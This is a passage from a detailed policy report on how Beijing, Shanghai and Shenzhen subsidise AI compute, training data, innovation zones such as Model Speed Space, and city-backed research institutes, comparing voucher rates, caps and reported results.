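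A city can help a data centre without funding it. Data centres need permission to use large amounts of energy, and Shanghai's 2023 measures offered qualifying centres faster approval. The 2025 plan added a promise to secure their electricity supply. Direct support for construction is smaller and goes to particular kinds of hardware. The Shanghai commission's July 2025 measures to expand the use of AI, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*, offer up to 10% of the cost of a computing facility if it uses technology under Chinese control.

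Support usually depends on energy efficiency, which engineers measure by dividing a data centre's total electricity use by the amount that reaches its computers. To get on Shanghai's list of recommended compute suppliers, a company must show a measured ratio of no more than 1.25, meaning that cooling and other overheads use at most a quarter as much electricity as the computers (the commission's 2025 call for suppliers). CGTN's *Beijing targets 200,000 petaflops of computing capacity by 2027* (2026) reports that Beijing plans to upgrade 40 older data centres in 2026 and will charge higher electricity prices to those that use more energy than its standards allow.

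Shenzhen's main project is the third phase of Pengcheng Cloud Brain, which was due to start by the end of 2023. In October 2024 Luo and Chen still described it as a project to develop, so it was probably not yet providing much compute.

### Paying part of the rent

Vouchers have the most detailed rules of the subsidy instruments. They set a rate, which is the share of a firm's bill that the government will pay, and usually a cap on how much one applicant can receive. The subsidy reaches the cap when the bill equals the cap divided by the rate, and the firm pays all rent above that amount.

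Shenzhen introduced "training vouchers" (训力券) in November 2024. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) offered companies, universities and research institutes up to half the cost of renting compute to train large models. Firms less than a year old could get 60% in their first year if they spent at least 500,000 yuan. The caps were low, at 3 million yuan a year for small and medium-sized firms and 2 million for larger ones.

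Those caps soon changed. In December 2024 the city announced up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models, under two-year measures (Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry*, 2024). By February 2025 the limit had risen to 10 million yuan per firm, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025). The bureau's October 2025 guide kept the 50% and 60% rates, added a minimum spend of 500,000 yuan a year for every applicant, and narrowed what the voucher covers. Running a model qualifies only if it is done to check the results of a stage of training, so a company can't use the voucher to run models for its customers.

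The process in Shenzhen has six steps:

1. A compute supplier applies to join the city's approved list. It needs a telecoms licence, at least 300 petaflops of capacity and a system that logs usage, according to the bureau's guide for suppliers.
2. A developer signs a contract with a supplier on the list.
3. The developer sends the bureau the contract, audited accounts, tax records and proof that the project's leaders work full-time in Shenzhen.
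4. Officials check the application, publish the proposed awards for objections and issue the voucher. They allow themselves 60 working days.
5. The developer uses the voucher to pay up to half of the bill and pays the rest in cash.
6. The supplier delivers the compute and then redeems the voucher from the bureau.

The last step protects the city from paying for compute that nobody used. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) caps the payment at half the final bill, or 60% for new firms, whatever the face value of the voucher. The supplier and the developer must have no ownership ties, and no organisation can both hold and accept vouchers. Without these rules, a company could rent chips to its own subsidiary at an inflated price and collect half from the city.

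The arrangement also helps a start-up's cash flow, because the supplier waits for the government's money. But in Beijing the user pays first, and the city's economy bureau later reimburses part of the cost, only for compute that the supplier has already delivered.

Beijing's city-wide subsidy was modest at first. Under the bureau's 2024 voucher rules, a software or manufacturing company could recover up to 20% of the cost of a computing contract, with a cap of 2 million yuan a year. The company had to pay roughly the market price and use the computing power for models in an industry or public service, such as medicine or law. The vouchers did not cover storage, networking or security services.

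For 2026 the bureau replaced the single rate with four, which it sets out in *算力券政策申报说明* (2026).

| Who can apply | Highest rate | Cap (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| New-type research institutes working on world models, embodied intelligence, AI for science or agents | 50% | 30 million |
| Projects on a national task list or in line with two city plans, with compute contracts of at least 20 million yuan | 20% | 5 million |
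| Open-source projects | 20% | 1 million |
| Models and agents newly registered since 1 January 2026 | 10% | 0.3 million |

Beijing offers its best terms to research institutes rather than companies, for work close to the "new paths" to general AI in measure 11. An institute can claim half of its costs until its bill reaches 60 million yuan, while a start-up with a newly registered chatbot reaches its cap at 3 million. These terms suggest that by 2026 Beijing placed a much higher priority on research into possible successors to today's chatbots than on new chatbots.

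Open-source developers get an easier procedure. They publish their project on one of several approved platforms, including Alibaba's and Baidu's clouds, and a city agency chooses which projects to support. The platform then files the paperwork for them. All four groups must rent from a supplier that shares no owners, directors or profits with them, and national, city and district subsidies together can't exceed half the cost of the compute.

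Shanghai raised its maximum subsidy for renting computing power from 10% of the rent in its 2023 measures to 30% in its July 2025 measures. Under the 2023 measures, the rate depended on the size of the cluster and the quality of the results. China Daily had reported a 30% subsidy in July 2023, three months before the city issued those measures. The 2025 measures also allow the city and its districts to cover up to 100% of the rent for at most one year, with priority for young and small firms. Shanghai also plans "AI towns" that offer firms cheap space close together. Eligible companies there can receive compute vouchers worth up to 1 million yuan that cover their whole bill.

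Eligibility also changed. In 2023 the subsidy was for local organisations developing large models on compute from the city's pool. The 2025 measures offer it to anyone renting AI compute, although the rules for applicants may be stricter.

Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (6亿元) for the compute vouchers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) confirms the figure in English, but the business news site Yicai reported 6 billion yuan. At the 30% subsidy rate, 600 million yuan would support 2 billion yuan of rent.

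Districts add their own vouchers. Zhongguancun Science City's draft measures of February 2025, for the technology district in north-west Beijing, would cover up to half the cost of domestic compute. A firm could receive up to 20 million yuan a year, or more for a major project, from a district budget of 300 million. In October 2025 Beijing's sub-centre, the new administrative district in the east of the city, proposed covering up to 30% of a contract, capped at 500,000 yuan. Both texts are drafts for comment, and it is unclear whether either district adopted these terms. In Shenzhen, Longgang district's AI measures sort firms into five groups by revenue, each with its own cap. Longgang also wants to try giving firms compute in exchange for shares.

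### What one firm could get

The table shows the most a company could receive under each set of rules if it signed a one-year contract for 10 million yuan of compute and met all the other conditions.

| Rules | Rate | Cap (yuan) | Highest subsidy (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, October 2023 | 10% | None stated | 1 million |
| Beijing, 2024 | 20% | 2 million | 2 million |
| Shenzhen, November 2024 | 50% | 3 million, or 2 million for larger firms | 3 million, or 2 million |
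| Zhongguancun draft, February 2025 | 50%, domestic compute | 20 million | 5 million |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 30% | None stated | 3 million |
| Shenzhen, October 2025 | 50%, or 60% for new firms | 10 million | 5 million, or 6 million |
| Beijing sub-centre draft, October 2025 | 30% | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Beijing, 2026, open-source project | 20% | 1 million | 1 million |
| Beijing, 2026, new model | 10% | 0.3 million | 0.3 million |

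The rate alone can be misleading. The sub-centre's draft has the same 30% rate as Shanghai's 2025 measures, but its cap limits the subsidy to 5% of this firm's bill. The firm's contract would also be too small for Beijing's 2026 tier for large projects, which requires contracts of at least 20 million yuan.

Beijing's 2026 vouchers cover only compute delivered between 8 September 2025 and 31 March 2026. A firm that spreads 10 million yuan of rent evenly over a year would have spent about 5.6 million in that window. The two Beijing rows for 2026 would not change, because the caps would still apply. But a research institute on the 50% tier would have its subsidy cut from 5 million yuan to 2.8 million.

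A small, young firm in Shanghai could receive much more than the table shows. The measures set no cap on the 100% subsidy outside the AI towns, so the city and a district could in principle pay all 10 million yuan for a year. But 60 such awards would exhaust the voucher budget if the whole sum came from it, so officials will probably give most firms much less.

The caps also limit the value of vouchers to the biggest developers. A company that spends 500 million yuan a year on compute could get at most 10 million from Shenzhen's voucher, or 2% of that spending, which would hardly affect its decision to train a leading model. For a start-up with a compute bill of 2 million yuan, getting half of it back could pay for several more months of work.

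### Bonuses for domestic chips

Some of these subsidies are also meant to create customers for Chinese chip-makers. Developers have written much of their software for American chips, mainly Nvidia's, and moving it to another maker's chips takes time and money. Few developers want to be the first to switch. Without users, a chip-maker hears about fewer faults and earns less to spend on better software, so its chips remain unattractive. Subsidies can compensate developers for putting up with the early problems, which gives chip-makers the users they need to improve.

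The Zhongguancun draft applies its 50% subsidy rate to domestic compute (国产算力). If a training job would cost 10 million yuan on unsubsidised foreign chips, a firm would save money by using domestic chips as long as the job's full price on them stayed below 20 million yuan. Within that limit, domestic chips could be slower or harder to use and still cost the firm less. Any subsidy for the foreign chips would lower the limit.

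Other subsidies go to the buyers of hardware. In April 2024 Beijing's economy bureau said it would help companies buy Chinese-made graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, in proportion to their investment, but it did not disclose the amounts (South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*). Shanghai's 10% construction subsidy is also proportional to investment. Longgang district encourages voucher users to choose domestic chips and data centres in the district, which supports local data centre owners as well as the national chip industry.

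Beijing and Shanghai have set ambitious targets for domestic technology by 2027. Beijing aims to be able to build AI computing centres entirely with technology under Chinese control. China Policy's English summary overstates this as a goal of 100% domestic AI infrastructure, since the city could have that ability while still running thousands of foreign chips. Shanghai's officials want more than 70% of the city's AI compute to be "independent and controllable" (自主可控), meaning that foreign governments or suppliers can't cut it off. The phrase leaves officials some discretion over which products qualify.

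In addition to these bonuses, Beijing's 2026 voucher rules bar subsidies for compute on equipment that national authorities have declared a security risk or advised against using. The rules name no products, but if a national agency warned against a foreign chip, developers renting it in Beijing would lose their subsidy without any change to the city's policy.

Tying subsidies to domestic chips makes the aim of developing better models compete with the aim of building a domestic chip supply. A firm that wants to train the best possible model as soon as possible would usually choose the chips its engineers know, but the subsidy pays it to use domestic ones. City officials may think this is a reasonable trade-off for a supply of chips that the US government can't restrict, but some of the money then supports chip-makers more than model developers.

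### Capacity targets and results

Each city has also set targets for total compute. Beijing aimed for 45 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2025 and now plans for about 200 EFLOPS (200,000 petaflops) by 2027 (China Daily, 2026). Shanghai's December 2024 "Moulding Shanghai" plan set a target of 100 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. Three months later, the city issued a plan with a target of 200 EFLOPS by 2027. *Shanghai Accelerates the Localization Deployment of Intelligent Computing Chips* gives an earlier Shanghai target of just over 30 EFLOPS for 2025, but it is a weak source because it is a page by IBS Electronics, a components distributor.

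Shenzhen's targets for 2025 are smaller but more specific. The city wanted 25 EFLOPS for AI, 14 for general computing and 2 for supercomputing (Shenzhen Daily's *City sets target to take lead in computing power*, 2023). It measures these at different precisions (16, 32 and 64 bits per number, respectively), so adding them up to 41 EFLOPS would be meaningless. Beijing and Shanghai don't state a precision for their headline targets, so comparisons between the cities are unreliable. As a very rough guide, 200 EFLOPS is about three-quarters of IDC's estimate of China's total AI compute in 2022.

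Beijing's 2027 figure may also cover a larger area than its earlier one. When officials announced it, they described clusters in Hebei and Tianjin and supply from Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai, which have plentiful land and, according to CGTN, abundant renewable energy. They did not make clear how much of the 200 EFLOPS would be in the city itself.

It is unclear whether the cities met their targets for the end of 2025, which were 45 EFLOPS in Beijing, 100 in Shanghai and 25 in Shenzhen. Beijing's public platform had a little over 10 EFLOPS in March 2025, less than a quarter of the city's target, though other centres also count towards the target. The national government lacked basic information too, and in April 2025 three central agencies had local officials survey every AI and general computing facility, whether finished, under construction or planned. For the survey, Shanghai officials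 asked operators how many chips they had, what share were domestic and how full their racks were.

A data centre can have full racks and little work for them, so the more relevant measure is utilisation, the share of available compute that customers use. China Daily reports that in January 2026 Zhang Jinrui, an official at Beijing's economy bureau, said the city's subsidies had helped raise overall utilisation above 85%. If this is accurate, Beijing does not have a serious problem with idle chips. But Zhang did not explain how the bureau calculated the figure or which data centres it covers, and the bureau was reporting on its own program.

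Zhang also gave the best available figures on take-up. Since 2023, Beijing had spent over 700 million yuan on compute subsidies for nearly 100 companies and cut their computing costs by more than 15%. CGTN reported the same briefing but put the total at over 7 billion yuan. The lower figure is much more plausible. It averages about 7 million yuan per company, which is already more than a firm could have collected in three years under the 2024 cap, so some companies probably received larger grants by another route. The higher figure would average 70 million yuan per company. If the subsidies account for the whole 15% saving, it would also imply total compute bills of nearly 47 billion yuan for these companies.

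The corresponding numbers for Shanghai and Shenzhen are budgets, which are a poor guide to what firms received. Some of Shenzhen's vouchers may go unused, since its rules count any allowance a developer fails to redeem in one year against its limit for the next. The city had nonetheless approved three batches of suppliers by 2026, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, and was still taking applications from developers.

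## How do the cities supply training data?

Beijing's officials put data second in their 21 measures, after compute. According to Heide, they saw a shortage of good data as one of the main constraints on progress. A large model learns little about subjects its training data barely covers.

Chinese text is scarce on the open web. Wang and Zhi (2024), in *推动AI高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用*, cite research finding that 59.8% of the world's websites are in English and only 1.3% in Chinese. Chinese makes up 4.8% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. Wang and Zhi, who work at a state research institute for the information industry, add that machine translation can fill only part of the gap.

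These percentages somewhat exaggerate the problem. Chinese developers can also train on English text, and models carry over much of what they learn from one language to another. A count of websites also leaves out what people write inside apps, although outsiders can't freely collect that text.

### Collecting the data

Shanghai officials use five characters, 采洗标测用, for the stages of handling a dataset: collect, clean, label, test and use. To collect data, each city had to find organisations with useful data and give them a reason to share it.

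Beijing sought data through the same partnership plan that had brought in its compute suppliers. Nine of the founding partners joined to supply data, but Heide names only one, the Beijing Big Data Centre. The Beijing Municipal Government also promised to build Chinese corpora for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from raw data. The partnership plan has continued, and in September 2026 officials published a digital economy plan for Beijing to 2030 that includes a promise to improve it.

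Shanghai's approach was a corpus alliance (语料数据联盟), in which companies and other bodies would build and share corpora. In its 2023 measures, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization promised rewards linked to each member's contribution but set no amounts. Fourteen months later, in the "Moulding Shanghai" plan, officials were still proposing to "explore" how to share the revenue from opened corpora, so they had probably not decided what contributors would earn. They also suggested that corpus owners might exchange their corpora for company shares. They aimed for about 50 successful examples of open industry corpora in use by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether the city reached that target.

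Kupas (库帕思), which the local magazine Xinmin Weekly called China's first AI corpus company, started work in Shanghai in March 2024. Its chief executive, Huang Haiqing, said in early 2025 that it held 260T of finished corpora, divided between one general corpus and several for particular industries. The "T" probably stands for terabytes. If so, the figure is a poor guide to how much a model could learn from the collection, because an hour of video can take up as much space as a thousand books.

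Kupas promised 300 scarce datasets within three years. It had also begun producing synthetic data, which an AI model generates from real examples, and reasoning traces (思维链数据), step-by-step workings that teach a model to solve problems. Experts had told the magazine that developers were running out of real-world data.

### Cleaning and labelling

Raw data contains duplicates, errors and unwanted material, which developers remove with software. People then add labels, such as a description of a picture or a mark around a tumour in a scan. In measure 8, Beijing offered to support research on tools for cleaning, labelling and reviewing data. It also planned a "data training base", where it would expand labelling and try out commercial partnerships between organisations that hold data and organisations that use models.

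Measure 6 added a crowdsourcing platform for fine-grained labelling, with incentives for professionals to take part. Labelling a medical scan reliably takes a doctor rather than an ordinary worker, and doctors can earn more from other work.

The data training base was operating by 2025, when Beijing's economy bureau accepted certificates from the base as proof that a company had released a dataset. There is less evidence of progress on labelling. In February 2025, officials in Zhongguancun Science City proposed up to 100 million yuan for building a "high-end" labelling base. Beijing's September 2026 plan still lists building such a base as a task, and it is unclear whether the crowdsourcing platform ever opened.

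Shanghai reports more results for this stage. In its account of 2025, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality lists a public portal for corpus services, a second version of a platform of data-processing tools, and ten group standards for corpora. Developers in the city also released a text corpus in Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese, and a dataset of a million items recorded from real robots. Robot data is especially valuable because the web has no large archive of robot movements, so someone has to record them. However, the commission also reported a million-item robot dataset in its account of 2024, so it may have counted the same one twice.

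### Copyright and personal data

Most text and pictures belong to somebody, and a medical scan or a recorded call may identify a person. City officials can't waive national copyright or privacy law, so they require firms to prove or promise that their data is lawful.

The commission's 2025 call for suppliers requires a company joining Shanghai's list of recommended corpus suppliers to show that it has the right to use the intellectual property in its products. The company must also sign a pledge to obey laws including the Copyright Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Under the 2026 call for voucher applications, buyers who want a subsidy must sign a similar pledge, and a firm that breaks the rules must repay it.

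In its 2026 guide to corpus vouchers, Shenzhen's government services and data bureau requires applicants to submit a compliance report from a data exchange or a qualified law firm. If a corpus contains personal information or trade secrets, the applicant needs permission from the people or companies concerned. A firm that releases data to the public must also explain how it removed sensitive details and checked the result.

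A publisher selling its own archive could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a company that has copied text from millions of websites would need permission from too many owners. The subsidies therefore probably do more for specialised data with a clear owner than for the huge collections of web text that developers use in pre-training.

In 2023 Shanghai promised a framework that would use blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to protect intellectual property in training datasets. The record can show who registered a dataset and when, but not whether they had the right to register it.

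### Selling data and giving it away

All three cities want companies to trade corpora through data exchanges, which are government-approved marketplaces for data. Beijing promised in measure 4 to support trade through lawful exchanges, and Shanghai planned a corpus section at the Shanghai Data Exchange. Shenzhen goes furthest by giving vouchers only to firms that buy through an approved exchange, which confirms that the purchase is lawful and assesses the data's quality. Shanghai's 2026 call has no such condition.

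The cities pay buyers, sellers or companies that release data for free. The table shows the main terms.

| Rules | Who receives the money | Highest rate | Cap (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongguancun draft, February 2025 | Seller | 30% of the sale | 3 million |
| Beijing, 2025 | Firm or institute releasing data | None stated | 0.5 million |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Buyer | 30% of the contract | 5 million |
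| Shanghai "AI towns", July 2025 | Buyer | 100% | 1 million |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developer of a popular open-source corpus | None stated | 5 million |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Buyer | 30% of the purchase | 2 million |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Firm releasing data | None stated | 1 million |
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | Buyer | 20% of the contract | 1 million |
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | Firm releasing data | 20% of production cost | 0.3 million |

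A firm that bought a corpus for 10 million yuan could get up to 3 million back in Shanghai or 2 million in Shenzhen. It probably could not add Longgang's subsidy to Shenzhen's, because the city forbids firms from applying to several departments for the same purchase. As with compute, purchases from a related company don't qualify in either city.

Shanghai's July 2025 measures set aside 100 million yuan for corpus vouchers, one-sixth of what the city budgeted for compute vouchers. The vouchers cover 30% of purchases, up to 5 million yuan per buyer, so the budget would support about 333 million yuan of purchases, and 20 buyers receiving the maximum would exhaust it. The first of four application rounds planned for 2026 opened in May. The commission's sample audit form gives medical literature, CT scans and captioned pictures of landscapes as examples of purchases.

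Zhongguancun's draft would pay sellers instead, from a budget of 50 million yuan a year. A buyer's subsidy lets developers choose what they need from data already on sale, while paying sellers more directly encourages new datasets, which can each be sold to many customers. The draft covers industry data and records from real-world use, and names synthetic data and reasoning traces as emerging fields. Companies can generate synthetic data cheaply and in bulk, so officials would need a way to avoid paying for useless material. The draft would reward only data that has been sold, and only if an unrelated company uses it to develop or apply a large model. The amount would depend on the data's scale, quality and results.

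Beijing has weaker checks than Shenzhen on its rewards for releasing data for free. To apply for Beijing's "first release" reward, applicants grade the quality of their own datasets as excellent, good or acceptable, although officials also consider size, updates and results. Shenzhen sets minimum sizes. A firm that releases at least 100,000 items of pre-training text can receive up to 400,000 yuan, and one that releases at least 60 million can receive 400,000 to 1 million yuan. The maximum is 4 yuan per item at the lower threshold and less than 0.02 yuan at the higher one, so a firm with a very large collection has little financial reason to release all of it. Firms must also keep the data up to date for at least a year or lose the right to apply again.

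Shenzhen's data bureau accepted applications for 2026 until 10 November and allows itself 90 working days to decide, so it may not announce the winners until spring 2027.

### Who uses the data

It is much easier to find out what the cities have built than who has trained a model with it. Shanghai's science commission lists its portal, tools and standards but doesn't name customers, and Kupas's 260T figure measures how much data it holds rather than how much it has sold. The vouchers should eventually provide better evidence, because applicants have to submit contracts and explain what they used the data for.

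The users of one national corpus are better documented. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Aocang, a scientific corpus, in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). Its developers were adding it to several commercial models, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, and early tests showed that it improved the reasoning of the academy's own science model. Leading developers will evidently use a public corpus if it contains specialised material they can't easily get elsewhere.

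### Government data

City governments hold large amounts of potential training data in hospital records, court files and residents' complaints. In 2023 Beijing seemed willing to explore opening more of its data for training, according to Heide, but it has released little of the most useful kind.

Beijing says its open-data site held 1.4 billion records in 2025, and it aims to reach 1.7 billion by 2030. Many of the records are of little use for training a language model because they contain little connected prose. For example, a Beijing Municipal Government list, apparently of datasets the city has since taken offline, includes customs tables, heating companies' registrations and the locations of bottled-gas depots. Some of these datasets had stopped receiving updates after the responsible agency's duties changed.

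Beijing has offered one of its richer datasets for a specific project, but not for general release. The city's 12345 hotline, which residents call with complaints and requests, has accumulated about 140 million records. In a list of projects seeking technology partners, the city's government services and data bureau offered to use them to train a model for handling the hotline's calls.

Longgang district follows a similar rule. Xi Wei, a deputy director of its data bureau, told the state-run news site Huanqiu that the key was to install models locally so that government data never leaves the government's own systems. On that condition, he said, officials could boldly provide data for training. Beijing also plans wider use of a "data sandbox", a controlled environment where developers can work with data under supervision.

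These arrangements protect residents' privacy and still let officials benefit from AI, but they limit what model developers gain. A company may be able to use the records to improve a product it sells to the government, but not to improve its general chatbot. Medical data is under even tighter control. In the September 2026 plan, Beijing's officials said only that they would "explore" opening public health datasets, with identifying details removed, to the city's universities and research institutes, and did not mention companies.

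## How do innovation zones, city-backed institutes and funds work?

Firms anywhere in a city can apply for most of its vouchers, but officials also concentrate support in particular places. In an innovation zone, the government or a company it controls offers offices to firms in one industry and brings suppliers, advisers and investors into the same buildings. The cities also back research institutes that don't depend on selling products, and run investment funds that buy shares in AI developers.

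A start-up that moves into a zone usually pays less rent and gets easier access to compute. Advisers help it register its model with the internet regulator, which it must do before offering a chatbot to the public. Its staff may also find it easier to settle in the city. Under China's household registration system, people need permission to move their official residence to a big city, and without it they have less access to local schools and other services. In 2023, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and its partner agencies promised to support permits for people with scarce large-model skills. The promise is in the same measure as the zones but covers the whole city.

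### Model Speed Space in Shanghai

Model Speed Space (模速空间, or Mosu) is an incubator on the West Bund, a riverside area of Xuhui district. Its official English name is the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center. Builders started work on 20 August 2023 and handed over the first offices on 28 September, according to Zhoushan Evening News (2025). Some accounts therefore date the launch to August and others to September. The city issued its large-model measures three weeks after the handover, so when officials encouraged Xuhui and Pudong to set up such clusters, they were endorsing a project that Xuhui had already begun.

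The operator is Shanghai Large Model Ecosystem Development Co. Its chair, Yang Jingjing, is also deputy general manager of West Bund Group, the area's state-owned developer (Xuhui district government news account, 2026). Tenants include StepFun and MiniMax, two of China's better-known model developers, and Infinigence AI, which builds the software and infrastructure that models run on (China Securities Journal, May 2025).

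In *Shanghai's innovation center fuels AI large model development* (Zheng, 2024), the manager described five service platforms covering compute, open data, evaluation, finance and general services. By 2025 the operator listed compute, data, finance, recruitment and introductions to customers. It no longer listed evaluation, but it is unclear whether that service had ended.

Compute is the main attraction for tenants. In April 2024 the operator said they could use more than 50,000 graphics processors from nine companies, according to Shanghai Daily's *Shanghai accelerates AI model development with professional incubation base and upgraded models*. Suppliers such as SenseTime, Huawei and Tencent owned the chips and rented them out, possibly to other customers as well. In February 2025 Mosu, Infinigence and a state-owned electronics group, INESA, opened a "compute supermarket" that puts several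 suppliers on one platform (Gao and Sun, 2025). Tenants can receive a compute package worth 1 million yuan without applying for it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Inside Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center* (2025).

To apply for the larger compute rent subsidies, a firm needs a letter from the operator. In the letter, which is part of the city commission's application form, the operator confirms that the firm is a tenant, declares that it is developing well and recommends what percentage of its compute rent the city should pay. The operator sees its tenants every day and may know which are serious, but it also advertises their success, so it has a reason to recommend generous rates. The city also requires an audit of what each firm spent. In the "AI towns", operators can instead file applications on behalf of their tenants, according to the commission's 2026 call for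 voucher applications.

Mosu's first-floor shop lets the public try and buy tenants' products, including translation glasses and a stringless guitar, and the developers upstairs collect the feedback. In August 2026 the operator opened a café and workshop nearby with 3D printers and laser engravers, so founders can make a cheap prototype before looking for a manufacturer. Shanghai also looks for bigger customers among its state-owned companies. Eight of them recently published 50 problems they wanted AI firms to solve, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), a translation of an article in the state magazine *Outlook Weekly*.

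Tenants say they value their neighbours most. Infinigence had seven employees when it moved in and more than 200 two years later. Its chief executive, Xia Lixue, told Fan in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* that individual subsidies had contributed less to its growth than having compute, suppliers and engineers in one district. An executive at a 3D-modelling start-up that joined in May 2026 likewise said chance conversations had led to partners, investors and recruits. Both are satisfied tenants quoted in friendly articles, and Infinigence helps run Mosu's compute platform. Accounts from firms that moved in and failed would be better evidence of what the building contributes, but nobody seems to have published any.

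Xuhui has since extended its offer to people starting a company alone. Under measures from the end of 2025, they can get a free workstation for a year, and for a second year if they pass a review. They can also claim up to 2,000 yuan a month towards housing for three years, and up to 1 million yuan each in vouchers for compute, models and data.

### How big Mosu is

Published tenant counts range from about 100 to 1,200, mainly because some cover companies in the incubator and others cover companies in the surrounding district.

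| Date | In the incubator | In the wider cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nearly 100 start-ups | More than 200 large-model firms |
| May 2025 | More than 100 firms | Nearly 400 large-model firms |
| Spring 2026 | More than 200 firms | More than 900 large-model firms |
| June 2026 | More than 300 firms since opening | Not given |

The 2024 row comes from the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, and the next two from Zhoushan Evening News and the Fudan translation. The June 2026 figure, from the Shanghai broadcaster Knews (2026), seems to be cumulative, so it may include firms that have left. Fan writes that Mosu has attracted more than 500 companies, but China Securities Journal (July 2025) gives the same number for AI firms in the area around Mosu.

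The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's report on 2025 gives the highest figure, with more than 1,200 firms moving in. That count may include new sites elsewhere in Xuhui. The original building had filled up, and in June 2025 the operator announced ten more sites across the district, including one at a university and one run by INESA (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's foundation model hub expands to meet demand*, 2025). Mosu's own space grew by nearly 20,000 square metres in a year to more than 50,000, according to City News Service's *Youth Entrepreneurs at the Heart of Shanghai's AI Boom* (2026).

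The science commission reports that more than 35% of the firms Mosu has incubated have found investors and that over 20 are valued above 1 billion yuan. City News Service credits Mosu with over 60% (at least 95) of the 157 large models registered in Shanghai by April 2026.

Mosu's help probably explains only part of that high share, because Xuhui was a centre of the industry before the incubator opened. Sun (2023), in the *Xinmin Evening News*, counted nearly 200 generative AI companies and institutes there in October 2023. Three of the first eight developers to register large models under the national rules were in the district: MiniMax, SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In April 2024, when Mosu was seven months old, Xuhui had 15 of the 24 Shanghai firms with approved services, or 63%. A firm counted as a Mosu success may therefore have been likely to register a model even if it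 had rented an office elsewhere.

### Zhongguancun and Shenzhen's zones

Shanghai has since built other clusters across the river. Pudong's Model Power Community opened in August 2024 for firms that make chips, robots and other hardware. Zhangjiang AI Innovation Town followed in September 2025, with a target of 1,000 more companies within three years.

Beijing had less need to build a cluster because one had formed in Zhongguancun, around the universities of Haidian district, decades before large models existed. The research firm Hurun counted 19 of China's 50 most valuable AI companies in Beijing, 16 of them in Haidian, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List*.

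In February 2025, officials in Zhongguancun Science City proposed funding for firms, most of which were already there. Their draft measures set yearly limits that add up to 950 million yuan, including 300 million for research on new model designs and brain-inspired AI. An incubator's operator could receive up to 20 million yuan, depending on how its start-ups performed, and a key employee up to 1 million. Customers could also receive money. A company or institution that opened part of its business to AI developers could recover up to half the cost of the contract, to a maximum of 10 million yuan.

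Qianhai, a development zone in Shenzhen next to Hong Kong, relies more on rent subsidies and tax breaks. Under the Qianhai Authority's measures, AI firms can claim 60 yuan per square metre of office space each month for three years if they began operating there after the start of 2023 and have more than 20 million yuan of registered capital. The subsidy is capped at 3 million yuan a year, enough for about 4,170 square metres. Eligible companies pay 15% corporate income tax instead of the usual 25%, and foreign specialists get a refund of personal income tax above 15%.

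The capital requirement excludes many of the tiny start-ups that Mosu tries to attract, so Qianhai's offer suits established companies opening an office. The zone offers little support for research on models. It will pay a single reward of 1 million yuan for a large model with more than ten commercial uses, and at most 500,000 yuan towards a project on its yearly list of research problems. Other parts of Shenzhen also specialise, such as Bao'an in AI servers.

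### City-backed institutes

Few firms in these zones can fund years of work on an idea that may never become a product, so the cities rely partly on institutes for that work. In Beijing these are mostly the "new-type" research institutes that qualify for the city's best compute vouchers. They have government backing but more freedom than a university over hiring and spending.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. Its founding partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu. Its role is to do research that no single partner would do alone and to share the results. It has released a series of large models and the tools for training them.

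Beijing's other main institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu. According to Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation, the city's Party committee and government guided its creation, the science and education ministries backed it, and its partners are the same two universities. Its founders asked it to do basic research on "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human being, three years before the city promised in its measures to explore new paths to general AI.

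The Shanghai AI Laboratory also opened in 2020 with the city's backing, and is in Xuhui, near Mosu. It trains its own large models, but the city now wants it to help make Shanghai a national centre for AI in science. This assignment is closer to the needs of industry than the one Beijing gave Zhu. The laboratory has built a platform that gives researchers access to both supercomputers and AI chips, and a database of more than 25 million scientific papers. It is also working with a university and a battery company on energy storage materials.

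It is unclear how much money each city gives these institutes, so there is no good way to compare this spending with the vouchers.

In September 2024 Shanghai and the education ministry founded the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which combines research, teaching and investment. It admits only doctoral students and selected over 800 within a year. The city gave it large-scale compute and full control over its spending. Its professors choose projects much as investors would, putting money in early and planning how to get it out. They have incubated 24 companies with a combined value of more than 3 billion yuan.

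### How the investment funds work

When a city subsidizes a firm, it gets no direct return if the firm succeeds. An investment fund buys shares, which it can sell at a profit to invest again if the company grows. If the company fails, the fund loses its money. Shareholders also learn more about a company than officials who read its voucher application, and they may have some say in where it expands.

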